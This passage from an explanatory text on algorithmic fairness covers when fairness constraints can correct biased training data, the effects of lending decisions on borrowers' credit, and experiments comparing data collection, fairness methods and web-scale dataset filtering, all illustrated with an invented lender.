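ensures that it beats approving everyone. In each, the first term is the benefit of following the rule in group A, and the second is its apparent benefit in group B, which may be negative. In the example, the first condition gives 0.45 − 0.05, or 0.40. Group A has to be large enough, and its outcomes predictable enough, to outweigh the errors in group B's records. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and the noise is below 25%, both conditions hold however many of its records are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled positives and some negatives remain. If its share is at most a quarter, the noise can be anything below 33%.

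Other remedies recover the rule less often. The table summarizes Blum and Stangl's findings. Each "yes" for a constraint depends on conditions like those above.

| Remedy | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |
| Reweighting group B's positives | Yes | Yes | Not always |

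Equalized odds fails because mislabelled positives distort the false positive rate. In the files above, the true rule appears to approve 20% of group A's defaulters and 32% of group B's, so the constraint excludes it. Demographic parity also excludes it, because the rule approves 50% of group A but 40% of the people left in group B's files.

Reweighting gives group B's recorded positives more weight until the share of positives in group B matches group A's. It would work in this example, but it can fail when two biases offset each other. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group B are positive, the same share as in group A, and there is no noise. The records omit 200 of the 300 negatives and mislabel 50 of the positives as negatives. That leaves 50 positives and 150 negatives, still a quarter positive, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people whom the true rule would approve are recorded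 as negatives, so a model can't learn from the data whether to approve them.

The bias also has to affect a group's positives at random. It did not in the earlier example of selective labels, where the equal opportunity constraint created a gap.

### How far the result extends

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that the two conditions still guarantee recovery when the noise varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit and the base rates remain equal. This limit replaces η in the conditions. For constant noise, they proved that the conditions are also necessary.

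Most real data have no such limit, because some people have close to an even chance of repaying. Sharma and Deshpande therefore let the model leave uncertain cases to a person. For instance, it might decide only when the chance of repaying is below 20% or above 80%. Suppose the best model of this kind satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides. Then, under the same two conditions, training on the biased records gives the same decisions in those cases. The guarantee doesn't cover the applicants in between, who may be the majority.

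A third result covers any data and any type of model, but tolerates much less bias. The best model must already satisfy equal opportunity and must remain the best under slight distortions of the probabilities. If it can withstand distortions of 5%, the share of positives kept in the data must be within about 5% of the share of negatives kept. At this 5% level, if a group makes up a fifth of the population and has no missing records, the result allows up to a quarter of its positives to be mislabelled.

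Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions under which demographic parity would recover the true rule. These conditions seem to conflict with Blum and Stangl's findings, because they hold even in a simple case where the true rule violates demographic parity in the biased files. The two papers may be measuring approval rates on different populations.

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes unlimited records. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how many are needed in practice. They simulated people with three characteristics, a minority of 20% and noise of 40%, which is high but within the theorem's exact conditions. They then deleted some of the minority's positive cases and trained a simple model with seven parameters under equalized odds, a constraint that should also work for this kind of bias. The table shows how often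 the model's predictions matched the true rule on new cases, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of deletion.

| Training records | Agreement with the true rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 records and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, the model agreed with the rule on only about 64% of minority cases. With 3,000 records, ordinary training did better than constrained training when 20% or fewer of those positives were missing. The constraint helped at nearly every level of bias only with 30,000 records. Less noise would probably reduce the number of records needed, but many decision systems use far more complicated models, which tend to need more data.

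Akpinar and colleagues then violated the assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training records. Unequal base rates did the most damage. When the true rule approved 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's positives were missing, the constrained model agreed with the rule on 42% of minority cases, less often than random guessing would. With these base rates and this much noise, the true rule finds 86% of the majority's positives but 60% of the minority's. It therefore violates equalized odds even on perfect records, so enforcing equalized odds moves the model away from that rule.

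Recovery also failed when the labels were noisier in one group than in the other. This result matches the "no" for equalized odds in the table of remedies. Akpinar and colleagues did not test equal opportunity, which in theory can still work when some positives are mislabelled.

Two other tests show that a constraint can't supply missing information about individuals. When the researchers deleted 99% of the minority's records, regardless of label, agreement on minority cases fell to 69%. The constraint could set how often the model should approve the minority's positives, but about 60 records were too few for the model to learn which people were positives. Agreement dropped to 64% when one of the three characteristics was missing for everyone in the minority, but usually stayed above 95% when it was missing for only some of them.

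### When a constraint only moves errors

The lender can't tell from the biased files that they are biased. Suppose instead that the files are correct, and only 125 of the 750 people in group B repaid. The most accurate policy is then to decline everyone in group B, which makes 125 mistakes. Equal opportunity still gives the same model as before, but that model now makes 225 mistakes. With identical training data, the constraint corrects the decisions if the files are biased and adds 100 mistakes if they are correct.

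Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that no test based on scores, outcomes and group membership can distinguish. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's past conduct, such as a driving record, with something that merely reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only the person's wealth, which determines their chance of repaying a loan and differs between groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and see nothing wrong with the second. Yet the two situations can produce identical statistics, so both scores violate equalized odds to the same degree.

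A developer who wants to use a constraint to correct biased data therefore needs evidence from outside the training records. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. An audit of hiring, or a check of some recorded defaults against bank statements, could also provide such evidence. Without it, a constraint may still be worth imposing because people object to unequal treatment, but the developer has no reason to expect more accurate decisions. Chen and colleagues, who divide the gaps between groups into noise, bias and variance, take the opposing view that developers should generally fix unfairness by collecting better data rather than by constraining the model.

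The invented lender's original files are accurate, so a fairness constraint has no bias in them to correct. With equal opportunity, and if each default costs $120, the lender wrongly declines 18 fewer people in group B but wrongly approves 27 more. The constraint doesn't help it tell people who would repay from people who would default.

### What happens to borrowers later

Getting a loan can harm a borrower, because a default can damage their credit for years. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a single round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In the model, an approved person's score rises if they repay and falls if they default, and a declined person's score stays the same.

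Suppose a repaid loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 50. Without a constraint, the invented lender approves 36 people in group B who repay and 4 who default, which raises the average score of the group's 100 members by 16 points. Under equal opportunity, it approves 54 who repay and 31 who default, and the average rises by 11.5 points. Liu and colleagues call this *relative harm*, because the group still gains but would have gained more without the constraint. If the lender learned who pays their rent on time, it could approve 52 people who repay and 8 who default, and the average would rise by 22 points.

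A constraint can also lower a group's average score outright, which is called *active harm*. Suppose that in a small group, only 10 people in 100 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.4. A graph of the group's average gain against its approval rate, called an *outcome curve*, reaches 4 points when the lender approves the 10 high scorers, falls back to zero at an approval rate of 50% and is negative beyond that. If demographic parity requires the lender to match group A's approval rate of 80%, the small group's average falls by 3 points. The lender would rather do this than cut lending to group A, because the small group contributes so little to its profit.

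In this model, a lender without a fairness constraint causes no active harm if it needs a higher chance of repayment to make money than borrowers need to benefit on average. Here the lender needs 55% and borrowers need 50%. This condition is plausible for many loans, since a lender may lose the whole loan in a default but earns only interest when a borrower repays. It may not hold for a lender that profits from late fees.

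Neither fairness measure is always safer. When two groups' scores have the same spread but different averages, equal opportunity can avoid harm that demographic parity causes, because it tends to add fewer loans. But equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the lender already approves a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's, while approving fewer of its members overall. This might happen when the group has a few very strong applicants and many very weak ones.

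The case for a constraint is stronger when the lender's scores systematically underestimate how likely members of group B are to repay. The lender then approves too few of them, so additional loans are more likely to go to people who will repay. This fits Blum and Stangl's result, since in both cases the constraint does the most good when the data make a group look worse than it is.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct policy, in which a lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then chooses the approvals that raise the disadvantaged group's average score most. For group B, with the facts originally on file, that would mean approving only the 40 high scorers. To choose correctly, the lender has to predict the effects of both approving and refusing loans. If every refusal lowered the applicant's score by 15 points, approving the low scorers would be better for the group,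 because they would lose an average of 10 points if approved and 15 if refused.

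## Experiments that compare data changes with fairness constraints

The hypothetical lender can help the reliable borrowers it turns away in group B by finding out who pays their rent on time or by imposing equal opportunity on its existing scores. The table compares these remedies, assuming that the lender checks the rent payments of group B's 60 low scorers and loses $120 on each default.

| Remedy | Gap in true positive rates | Profit |
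|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 points | $9,360 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 points | $7,920 |
| Rent records | 3 points | $10,480 minus the cost of the checks |
| Both | 0 points | $10,250 minus the cost of the checks |

If a check costs less than about $19, the rent records raise profit even without a fairness rule. Between $19 and $39, they are worth buying only if the lender has to meet the rule. Above $39, it is cheaper to meet the rule without them.

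A sound comparison needs the same task, test cases and fairness measure for every remedy. It also needs to report the money, extra records or lost accuracy each remedy involves, and to include enough test cases from each group. If two groups have error rates near 20% and 400 test cases each, the measured gap typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance. Using the same test cases for every remedy helps because an unusually hard set then affects them all.

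Some changes to the data add information, such as collecting new records, gathering new facts about people or rechecking labels. Others only rework what the lender already has, such as copying or reweighting a small group's records, deleting suspicious records or generating artificial ones from those on file. Researchers often call all of these data interventions, so a finding that data interventions work badly may not apply to collecting new data.

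### Adding patients from another hospital

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, by Tan, Shen and Chen, compares adding patient records with adjusting the finished model. It uses the same 12 hospitals as the 2024 study on choosing which hospitals' data to combine. For each hospital, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, then added either 1,000 patients from another hospital or 1,000 more from the same one. They tested each version on 400 patients from the original hospital and measured accuracy separately for Black, white and "other" patients.

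Adding the same data often helped one group and hurt another. At hospital 458, adding data from any hospital raised accuracy for Black and white patients but nearly always lowered it for "other" patients. Adding more of a hospital's own data usually helped, but data from some other hospital typically helped more.

The researchers tested three rules for choosing a source: the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from the group are most similar to those at the test hospital. With two of the three types of model, no rule reliably predicted a gain for any group. With the third, a neural network, all three rules did, but only for Black patients. Alloula and colleagues had likewise found, using images and online comments, that a group's share of the training data often made little difference.

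Tan and colleagues also predicted deaths at a Boston hospital, treating emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate data sources. Adding emergency patients to the urgent training data barely changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy for one minority group by 4.2 points. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether this group was Black or Asian patients. The urgent data included only 17 Black and 12 Asian patients, so the result is weak evidence in either case.

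### Mean discrepancy

One quantity did track changes in a group's accuracy. Tan and colleagues define a group's *mean discrepancy* as

|share of the group that the model predicts to be positive − share that is actually positive|.

The hypothetical lender approves 40% of group B, but 60% would repay, so the discrepancy is 20 points. It approves 80% of group A, and 80% would repay, so the discrepancy is zero.

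The two shares differ only if the model makes more mistakes of one kind than of the other. In group B, the lender wrongly declines 24 people and wrongly approves 4, and the difference is 20. The total number of mistakes can't be smaller than this difference, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

Group B's accuracy therefore can't exceed 80%, and it is actually 72%. A low discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy, because the two kinds of mistake can cancel out, as they do in group A, where the lender makes eight of each.

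Across the hospitals, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. When added data reduced a minority group's discrepancy, its accuracy also tended to rise. This may be because death rates differ between hospitals, so patients from elsewhere can move a model's predictions for a group towards or away from the group's true rate at the test hospital. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the discrepancy almost equals the error rate when nearly all of a model's mistakes are of one kind. This can easily happen when the outcome is rare, as death usually is in intensive care, because most of the model's mistakes may then be missed deaths.

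Tan and colleagues recommend adding the data source that most reduces the discrepancy for the group a developer wants to help. To apply this rule, the developer has to train a model with each possible source and know how common the outcome is in the group. A developer who also knows each patient's outcome could measure accuracy directly. The rule is more useful to a hospital that knows a group's overall death rate but can't yet match outcomes to individual predictions.

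### Adding data and then calibrating

After adding data, Tan and colleagues calibrated the models with *isotonic regression*, which replaces scores with observed rates of the outcome but never reverses the ranking of two patients. For this step, they set aside another 200 patients drawn from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on 1,000 of the hospital's own patients.

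| Source added | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4.2 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Best, then calibration | 3.4 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Median | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Median, then calibration | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst, then calibration | −5.9 | −13.0 | 1.2 |

The paper concludes that adding data and then calibrating generally works best. With the best source, calibration raised the average gain across the three groups from 4.2 to 5.0 points, although the gain for Black patients fell. The paper also states that calibration improved the worst outcomes, but its figures show this only for white patients. With the worst source, calibration increased the loss for "other" patients from 3.4 to 13 points. The adjustment probably suited white patients best because they made up most of the calibration sample at nearly every hospital.

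Tan and colleagues found that the best data source without calibration nearly always beat the worst source with calibration, and concluded that choosing data well matters more than calibrating. But a developer doesn't know in advance which source is best, and the table has no row for calibration without added data. Choosing the best of 12 results also exaggerates the benefit. If the added data had no effect and chance typically moved a group's accuracy by 2.5 points, the best source would still appear to add about 4 points and the worst to subtract about 4. The uncalibrated results for Black patients look much like this.

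### Simple thresholds against complex methods

Most other experiments keep the data fixed and compare fairness methods. Since Hardt and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for each group in 2016, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on them. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies two errors that distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers built the competing methods on different models, so a method could look better because its model was more accurate. They also required thresholds to close the gap between groups completely but allowed the other methods to leave a small gap, which made it easier for those methods to reach higher accuracy.

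Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a constrained one is 77% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt use a method they call *unprocessing*, which keeps the constrained model's scores but sets new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring the gap. If the constrained model then reaches only 79%, its scores are less useful than the ordinary model's. Setting thresholds on the ordinary model's scores to leave a gap of 5 points should therefore give at least the 77% accuracy that the constrained model had originally.

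They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records, including the census tasks of Ding and colleagues. For each task, they tried 50 settings of each of 20 methods. These included four ordinary types of model and versions of them with fairness methods, such as the training game of Agarwal and colleagues. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models for the task and pick the most accurate, ignoring fairness.
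2. Choose group thresholds for this model at each permitted gap in equalized odds, in steps of one percentage point.
3. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new test records.

In the census tasks, the single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every gap size. Methods that altered the data before training gave the poorest combinations of accuracy and fairness, but they only transformed existing records. Some constrained models were more accurate than ordinary ones before any adjustment, possibly because they used more computation in training. The training game took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

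The result fits the theory described earlier, in which group thresholds are optimal if the scores are the best possible predictions. Cruz and Hardt think modern methods probably come close to such scores on tables like these. They did not test images or text, and they studied only equalized odds. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) later compared methods on artificial records generated with random noise to protect people's privacy. Adjusting the finished model's outputs remained reliable, while methods applied to the data or during training were more fragile.

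### One constraint in eight evaluations

Even a good method can be unnecessary or badly applied. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used the Fairlearn toolkit to apply group thresholds to models that predict reoffending, income, bar exam results, school grades, health care use, and defaults on consumer and farm loans. Each of the eight evaluations used two or three types of model, for a total of 21 cases.

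Narla set the thresholds for demographic parity. The gap started above 20 points in 14 cases, and the thresholds narrowed it in nine of them. It started below 5 points in four cases, and the thresholds widened it in three. In the remaining three cases, all from the health care data, the gap started between 7 and 9 points, and the thresholds narrowed it in two.

Each of the five large gaps that widened depended on how Narla had measured the gap or chosen the thresholds. The table shows the gaps in percentage points before and after the constraint, first as originally measured and then with one of two checks. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

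| Data and model | Original result | Result with check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | Group size |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 | Group size |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 | Group size |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | Group size |
| School grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | New records for thresholds |

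The group size check leaves out groups with fewer than 30 test records. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and the COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The rate for a group of one is either 0% or 100%, so a single prediction could determine the gap for the whole test set. The check excluded only 8 of 1,235 people from the COMPAS test set and 30 of 20,000 from the census test set, but it changed the conclusion in four cases. A tiny group can make a gap appear to close as easily as grow, so the check also helps avoid overstating the method's benefits.

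The other check used different records to choose the thresholds. The random forest had fit its training records so closely that it classified every student in them correctly. Thresholds that suited its scores for those students did not suit its less certain scores for new ones. When Narla held out a quarter of the training data and used it to choose the thresholds, the gap nearly disappeared. The dataset had only 395 students, so some of that improvement may be due to chance. In the health care data, the same check changed the random forest's result from a rise of 16 points to a fall of 5. For the other two types of model, it made the improvements smaller, perhaps because fewer records remained for training.

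Two of the eight evaluations used the same 18,692 law students, so there were seven independent datasets. Five of the nine large gaps that narrowed were in those two evaluations. If the students are counted once, the thresholds narrowed 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps, depending on which evaluation is dropped. With the group size check, the count rises to 10 of 11 or 11 of 12.

The evidence that thresholds harm models that are already nearly fair is much weaker. The gaps in farm lending grew from 0.5 to 1.6 points and from 0.9 to 3.1, but these were differences between types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. In consumer lending, one gap rose from 1.8 to 1.9 points and the other fell from 2.4 to 1.8. Because Narla's measure can't be negative, random variation tends to enlarge gaps that start near zero.

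Constraints that made predictions fairer could also do harm. Before the constraint, one consumer lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest incomes as for the quarter with the highest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income group would default, up from under 4%. The true rate was 20%. A lender that followed the new predictions would refuse people at similar rates across income groups, but would refuse many more people in every group.

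The constraint may not have caused this increase. The original models used an ordinary cutoff, while the new thresholds maximized *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on positives and on negatives. When defaults are rare, this goal tends to increase the number of predicted defaults. Narla acknowledges that the design doesn't separate the effect of the fairness constraint from the effect of the new goal. Unprocessing could separate them by choosing thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy without a constraint.

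### Combining several methods

If unfairness enters at several stages, correcting the data, constraining the training and adjusting the outputs together seems sensible. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested this idea with a toolkit that applies fairness methods separately and in combination. They first created artificial medical datasets, each with a known bias that one of the methods should be able to correct. Single methods narrowed the gap in equalized odds by an average of 1.8 points, with a 0.4-point loss of accuracy. Combinations narrowed it by an average of 3.3 points, with a 2.1-point loss.

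They then predicted which patients with an irregular heartbeat would have a stroke within two years. They trained seven types of model on 8,777 patients and tested them on 2,383 from other states and later years, comparing four groups defined by race and sex.

| | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that narrowed the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
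| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Average change in accuracy | −1.5 points | −2.6 points |

About three quarters of the runs did not narrow the gap. Combinations succeeded slightly more often than single methods, but they widened the gap more on average. The methods had worked on artificial data because the researchers had matched the planted biases to the remedies. In the stroke data, nobody knew what had caused the gaps. The training and test patients also differed. 7% of the training patients had a stroke, compared with 15% of the test patients, and Black patients made up 9% of the training data but 28% of the test data, so adjustments that suited the training patients may not have suited the test patients.

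The best combination reweighted the records and then trained several random forests on samples with equal numbers from each group. Both steps gave the under-represented groups, this study's equivalent of group B, more influence. The combination reduced the gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points and the AUC by only 0.01. But Souligne and colleagues picked it from many runs, and the test set probably included only about 50 strokes among Black women and 50 among Black men. A difference of 5 points in a group's true positive rate would then correspond to two or three patients.

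### When the data have already lost a group

A constraint applied late is also limited by what earlier steps left in the data. *Dataset distillation* replaces a large dataset with a much smaller artificial one, so that models trained on either perform similarly. Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, studied how this affects minority groups.

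A common approach turns each image into a list of numbers and adjusts the artificial images until their average matches the average of the real ones in the same class. Suppose 90% of the real images of a digit have a red background and 10% a green one. If each image is described by a single number, and the red images average 0 and the green ones 10, the artificial images will average 1, which is 1 away from the red average and 9 away from the green. A group's distance from the artificial images depends on both how rare it is and how much it differs from the other groups, so balancing the numbers of images would not remove every difference in distance.

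The proposed method, COBRA, averages each group separately, then weights the groups equally. The target in the example becomes 5, equally far from both groups. Moslemi and colleagues compared COBRA with two ordinary remedies, reweighting the groups during distillation and training the final model with a fairness objective without changing the distilled images. The table shows the gap in equalized odds, in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. Each distilled set had ten images per class.

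| Method | Digits on coloured backgrounds | Colour and grey photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 100.0 (20%) | 56.3 (37%) | 44.8 (65%) |
| Fairness objective afterwards | 100.0 (29%) | 50.2 (33%) | 37.9 (61%) |
| Reweighting during distillation | 13.5 (94%) | 25.6 (45%) | 14.1 (66%) |
| COBRA | 13.0 (95%) | 20.2 (45%) | 15.7 (70%) |

A model trained on all the original digits had a gap of only 10 points and was 98% accurate, so the full dataset contained enough information about every group. Ordinary distillation discarded much of that information, and the fairness objective could not recover it. Reweighting worked much better because it took place while the original images were still available, and it changed which information distillation kept without adding any.

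With another distillation method, however, the late fairness objective gave the smallest gap on the faces, 30.2 points compared with 32.9 for COBRA, although accuracy was 57% instead of 65%. Ten images per class is also extreme compression, and Moslemi and colleagues tested only images. The same problem could arise if a lender reduces its training data to a few typical borrowers from each branch, because a later constraint can't recover the discarded information about seasonal workers.

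### How rarely researchers test new data

Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 79 papers on improving fairness by changing data. Of these, 38 were surveys and 41 proposed or tested particular changes. The reviewers separated papers that extend data with newly collected information from those that refine existing data, and they counted generating artificial records from existing ones as refinement.

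They classified 35 of the 41 papers as refinement and six as extension, and none as both. The most common approach, used in 23 papers, was to remove records that seemed noisy or biased, or to reduce their influence. Thirteen papers dealt with label quality. Five of the six extension papers concerned new records. The sixth, the Wisconsin court study by Li and colleagues, concerned new facts or new labels. It analysed how choices about what to collect affect fairness but offered no method for making them.

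Even the count of six may overstate how often researchers collect new data. In four of the papers, those by Asudeh, Chen, Li, and Hasan and Pradhan, with their colleagues, the researchers used existing datasets and treated held-back records as new. But the review's search terms also missed relevant work, including the allocation experiments of Rolf and colleagues and the sampling strategies of Cai and colleagues. Deck and colleagues suggest that researchers favour repairing data because collecting more is expensive and its benefits are hard to predict.

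The review catalogues methods without comparing how well they work, and the experiments above can't provide that comparison either. Cruz and Hardt, Narla, and Souligne and colleagues all kept the available records fixed. Tan and colleagues added real patients, but calibration doesn't constrain the gap between groups, and they reported changes in accuracy rather than in equalized odds. A 4-point gain in one group's accuracy can't be ranked against a 4-point fall in the gap between two groups. None of these studies included the price of records, so none could fill in all four rows of the invented lender's table.

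A developer could make most of this comparison before collecting any new data. Deck and colleagues recommend withholding part of a dataset to see whether having it improves fairness. A lender, for example, could hide one branch's loans or one fact about its borrowers, train models with and without that information, and apply the same group thresholds to both. The result would show how much the information improved fairness, though new records might help less, especially if they came from people unlike those already on file.

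## Scale and filtering in datasets collected from the web

A lender that wants to use text or pictures rarely has enough of its own to train a model from scratch. It can start from a *pretrained* model, which another company has trained on huge numbers of web pages or images, and adapt it with its own records. Developers do the same to sort job applications or read X-rays. The adapted model keeps much of what it learned from the web data, which the lender usually can't inspect or add to.

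Suppose the invented lender asks applicants to explain gaps in their income in writing, and a pretrained language model turns each explanation into an embedding, as in the admissions test by Isley and colleagues. If many people in group B write in a dialect that was rare in the web data, the embeddings may blur the differences between their explanations. The lender would then have noisier information about group B, and more loan records of the same kind wouldn't remove the noise.

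The studies below test what models recognize or associate, and none of them examines decisions about loans or job applications. They show which gaps a decision system could inherit, but not how many decisions would change as a result. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for building datasets of captioned images, rejects any use of its data, or of models trained on it, for decisions about people.

### From web pages to training data

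A typical text dataset takes shape in six steps:

1. Collect pages, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages.
2. Estimate the probability that each page is in the wanted language, and drop pages below a threshold.
3. Score the quality of the rest, either with simple rules about punctuation and sentence length or with a classifier that has learned from Wikipedia pages as good examples and spam as bad ones.
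4. Remove harmful text, using a list of banned words or a classifier that recognizes abuse.
5. Delete duplicates.
6. Decide how much to use from each source and language.

Several of these steps can remove more text from some groups than from others. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that a language threshold would exclude nonstandard and minority varieties of English. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that quality classifiers may discard good text in dialects and colloquial language. Filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

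Modest differences in the share of pages that filters keep from each group compound when several filters are applied in sequence. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the collected pages, and three successive filters each keep 60% of the dialect's remaining pages and 80% of all others. Together they keep 22% of the dialect's pages and 51% of the rest, so the dialect's share falls to about 0.4%.

For images, developers collect pictures with their captions, and the quality score usually measures how well the two match. Many compute it with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into embeddings and places matching pairs close together. Such models can also label a picture without further training. The developer writes several captions, such as "a photo of a stove", and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

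### A hundred times more images

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. They collected the largest set from the web without filtering for quality or language, and drew the smaller ones from it at random. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in training, so models trained on the smaller sets saw each pair many times. The table shows results for the largest of three model sizes, in percent or percentage points.

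| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recognizing objects (ImageNet) | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Error in guessing where a household photograph comes from | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Gap between income levels in recognizing household objects | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Gap between world regions in recognizing objects | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Random images the model labels "male" rather than "female" | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |

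Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not significantly change results on standard tests, which mostly feature Western images, but clearly improved them on tests of other cultures. Rare languages also gained more than common ones. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the data, which is 360,000 pairs out of a billion but 36 million out of 100 billion. This fits the learning curves described earlier, in which a group's error depends on how many records it has, whatever its share.

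Wang and colleagues conclude that scale also narrows performance gaps. Their figures support this for regions, but barely for incomes. Averaged over the three model sizes, the regional gap fell from 3.8 to 3.3 points as the data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, and the income gap fell from 31.5 to 30.5.

Training on more data did not reduce the models' stereotypes. For instance, they still linked men with "manager" and women with "secretary". Such links probably depend on proportions in the data, which are the same in a random sample of the web of any size.

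### A billion unselected photographs

Earlier evidence for large, unfiltered datasets came from Meta. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained models on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram photographs from 192 countries. The models learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture. The researchers compared them with models trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs, mostly of objects and mostly from Western countries.

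In the first test, a model matched a photograph of a person to the most similar face in another collection. The match counted as correct if both people had the same gender. In the second, models identified objects in homes around the world. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Training data and model | Women, darker skin | Men, lighter skin | Low-income homes | High-income homes |
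|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 58.2 | 91.1 | 48.3 | 77.9 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 50.3 | 92.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Instagram, same network | 78.2 | 94.9 | 59.5 | 86.0 |
| Instagram, 10 billion parameters | 90.3 | 95.4 | 59.7 | 86.6 |

Accuracy rose for every group, and most for darker-skinned women. The second and third rows use the same network and training method, so the 28-point improvement for these women must come from the images or the longer training. The larger network then added another 12 points.

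In the household test, Goyal and colleagues report relative improvements of 23% for low-income homes and 10% for high-income homes with the same network. These are gains of 11 and 8 percentage points, so the gap shrank only from about 30 points to 27. A third test measured how often models gave people's faces labels such as "gorilla" or "prison". The Instagram models and the model trained on ImageNet without labels both rarely did this, so the low rate can't be attributed to the Instagram data.

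The comparison also can't separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their source. Instagram users mostly photograph people, and the sample contained more women than men. A much smaller set of photographs of people might have improved results on the first test just as much.

### Faces labelled "criminal"

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, reached the opposite conclusion about scale. They studied two public datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which contain about 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger, an increase of 15% (they report 12%, which allows for sampling error). If the samples are representative, the smaller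 dataset contains about 1.2 million such captions and the larger about 8 million.

A larger random sample of the same pages would contain the same share of hateful captions, so something besides size must have changed. One possible cause is the quality filter, which dropped pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3 from the smaller dataset but only those below 0.28 from the larger one. The larger dataset may also have drawn a higher share of its captions from worse parts of the web.

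Birhane and colleagues then tested models of the same design trained on each dataset. They had each model classify 597 standardized photographs of faces as "human being" or one of seven offensive labels, including "gorilla", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

| Result | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
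| All faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.9% | 75.4% |

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up covering 14 models, found that the effect depended on model size. With the larger dataset, the "criminal" label became 33% less common on average among the smaller models and 37.5% more common among the large ones. The large models labelled 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latino faces, 61% of white faces and 28% of Asian faces as "criminal".

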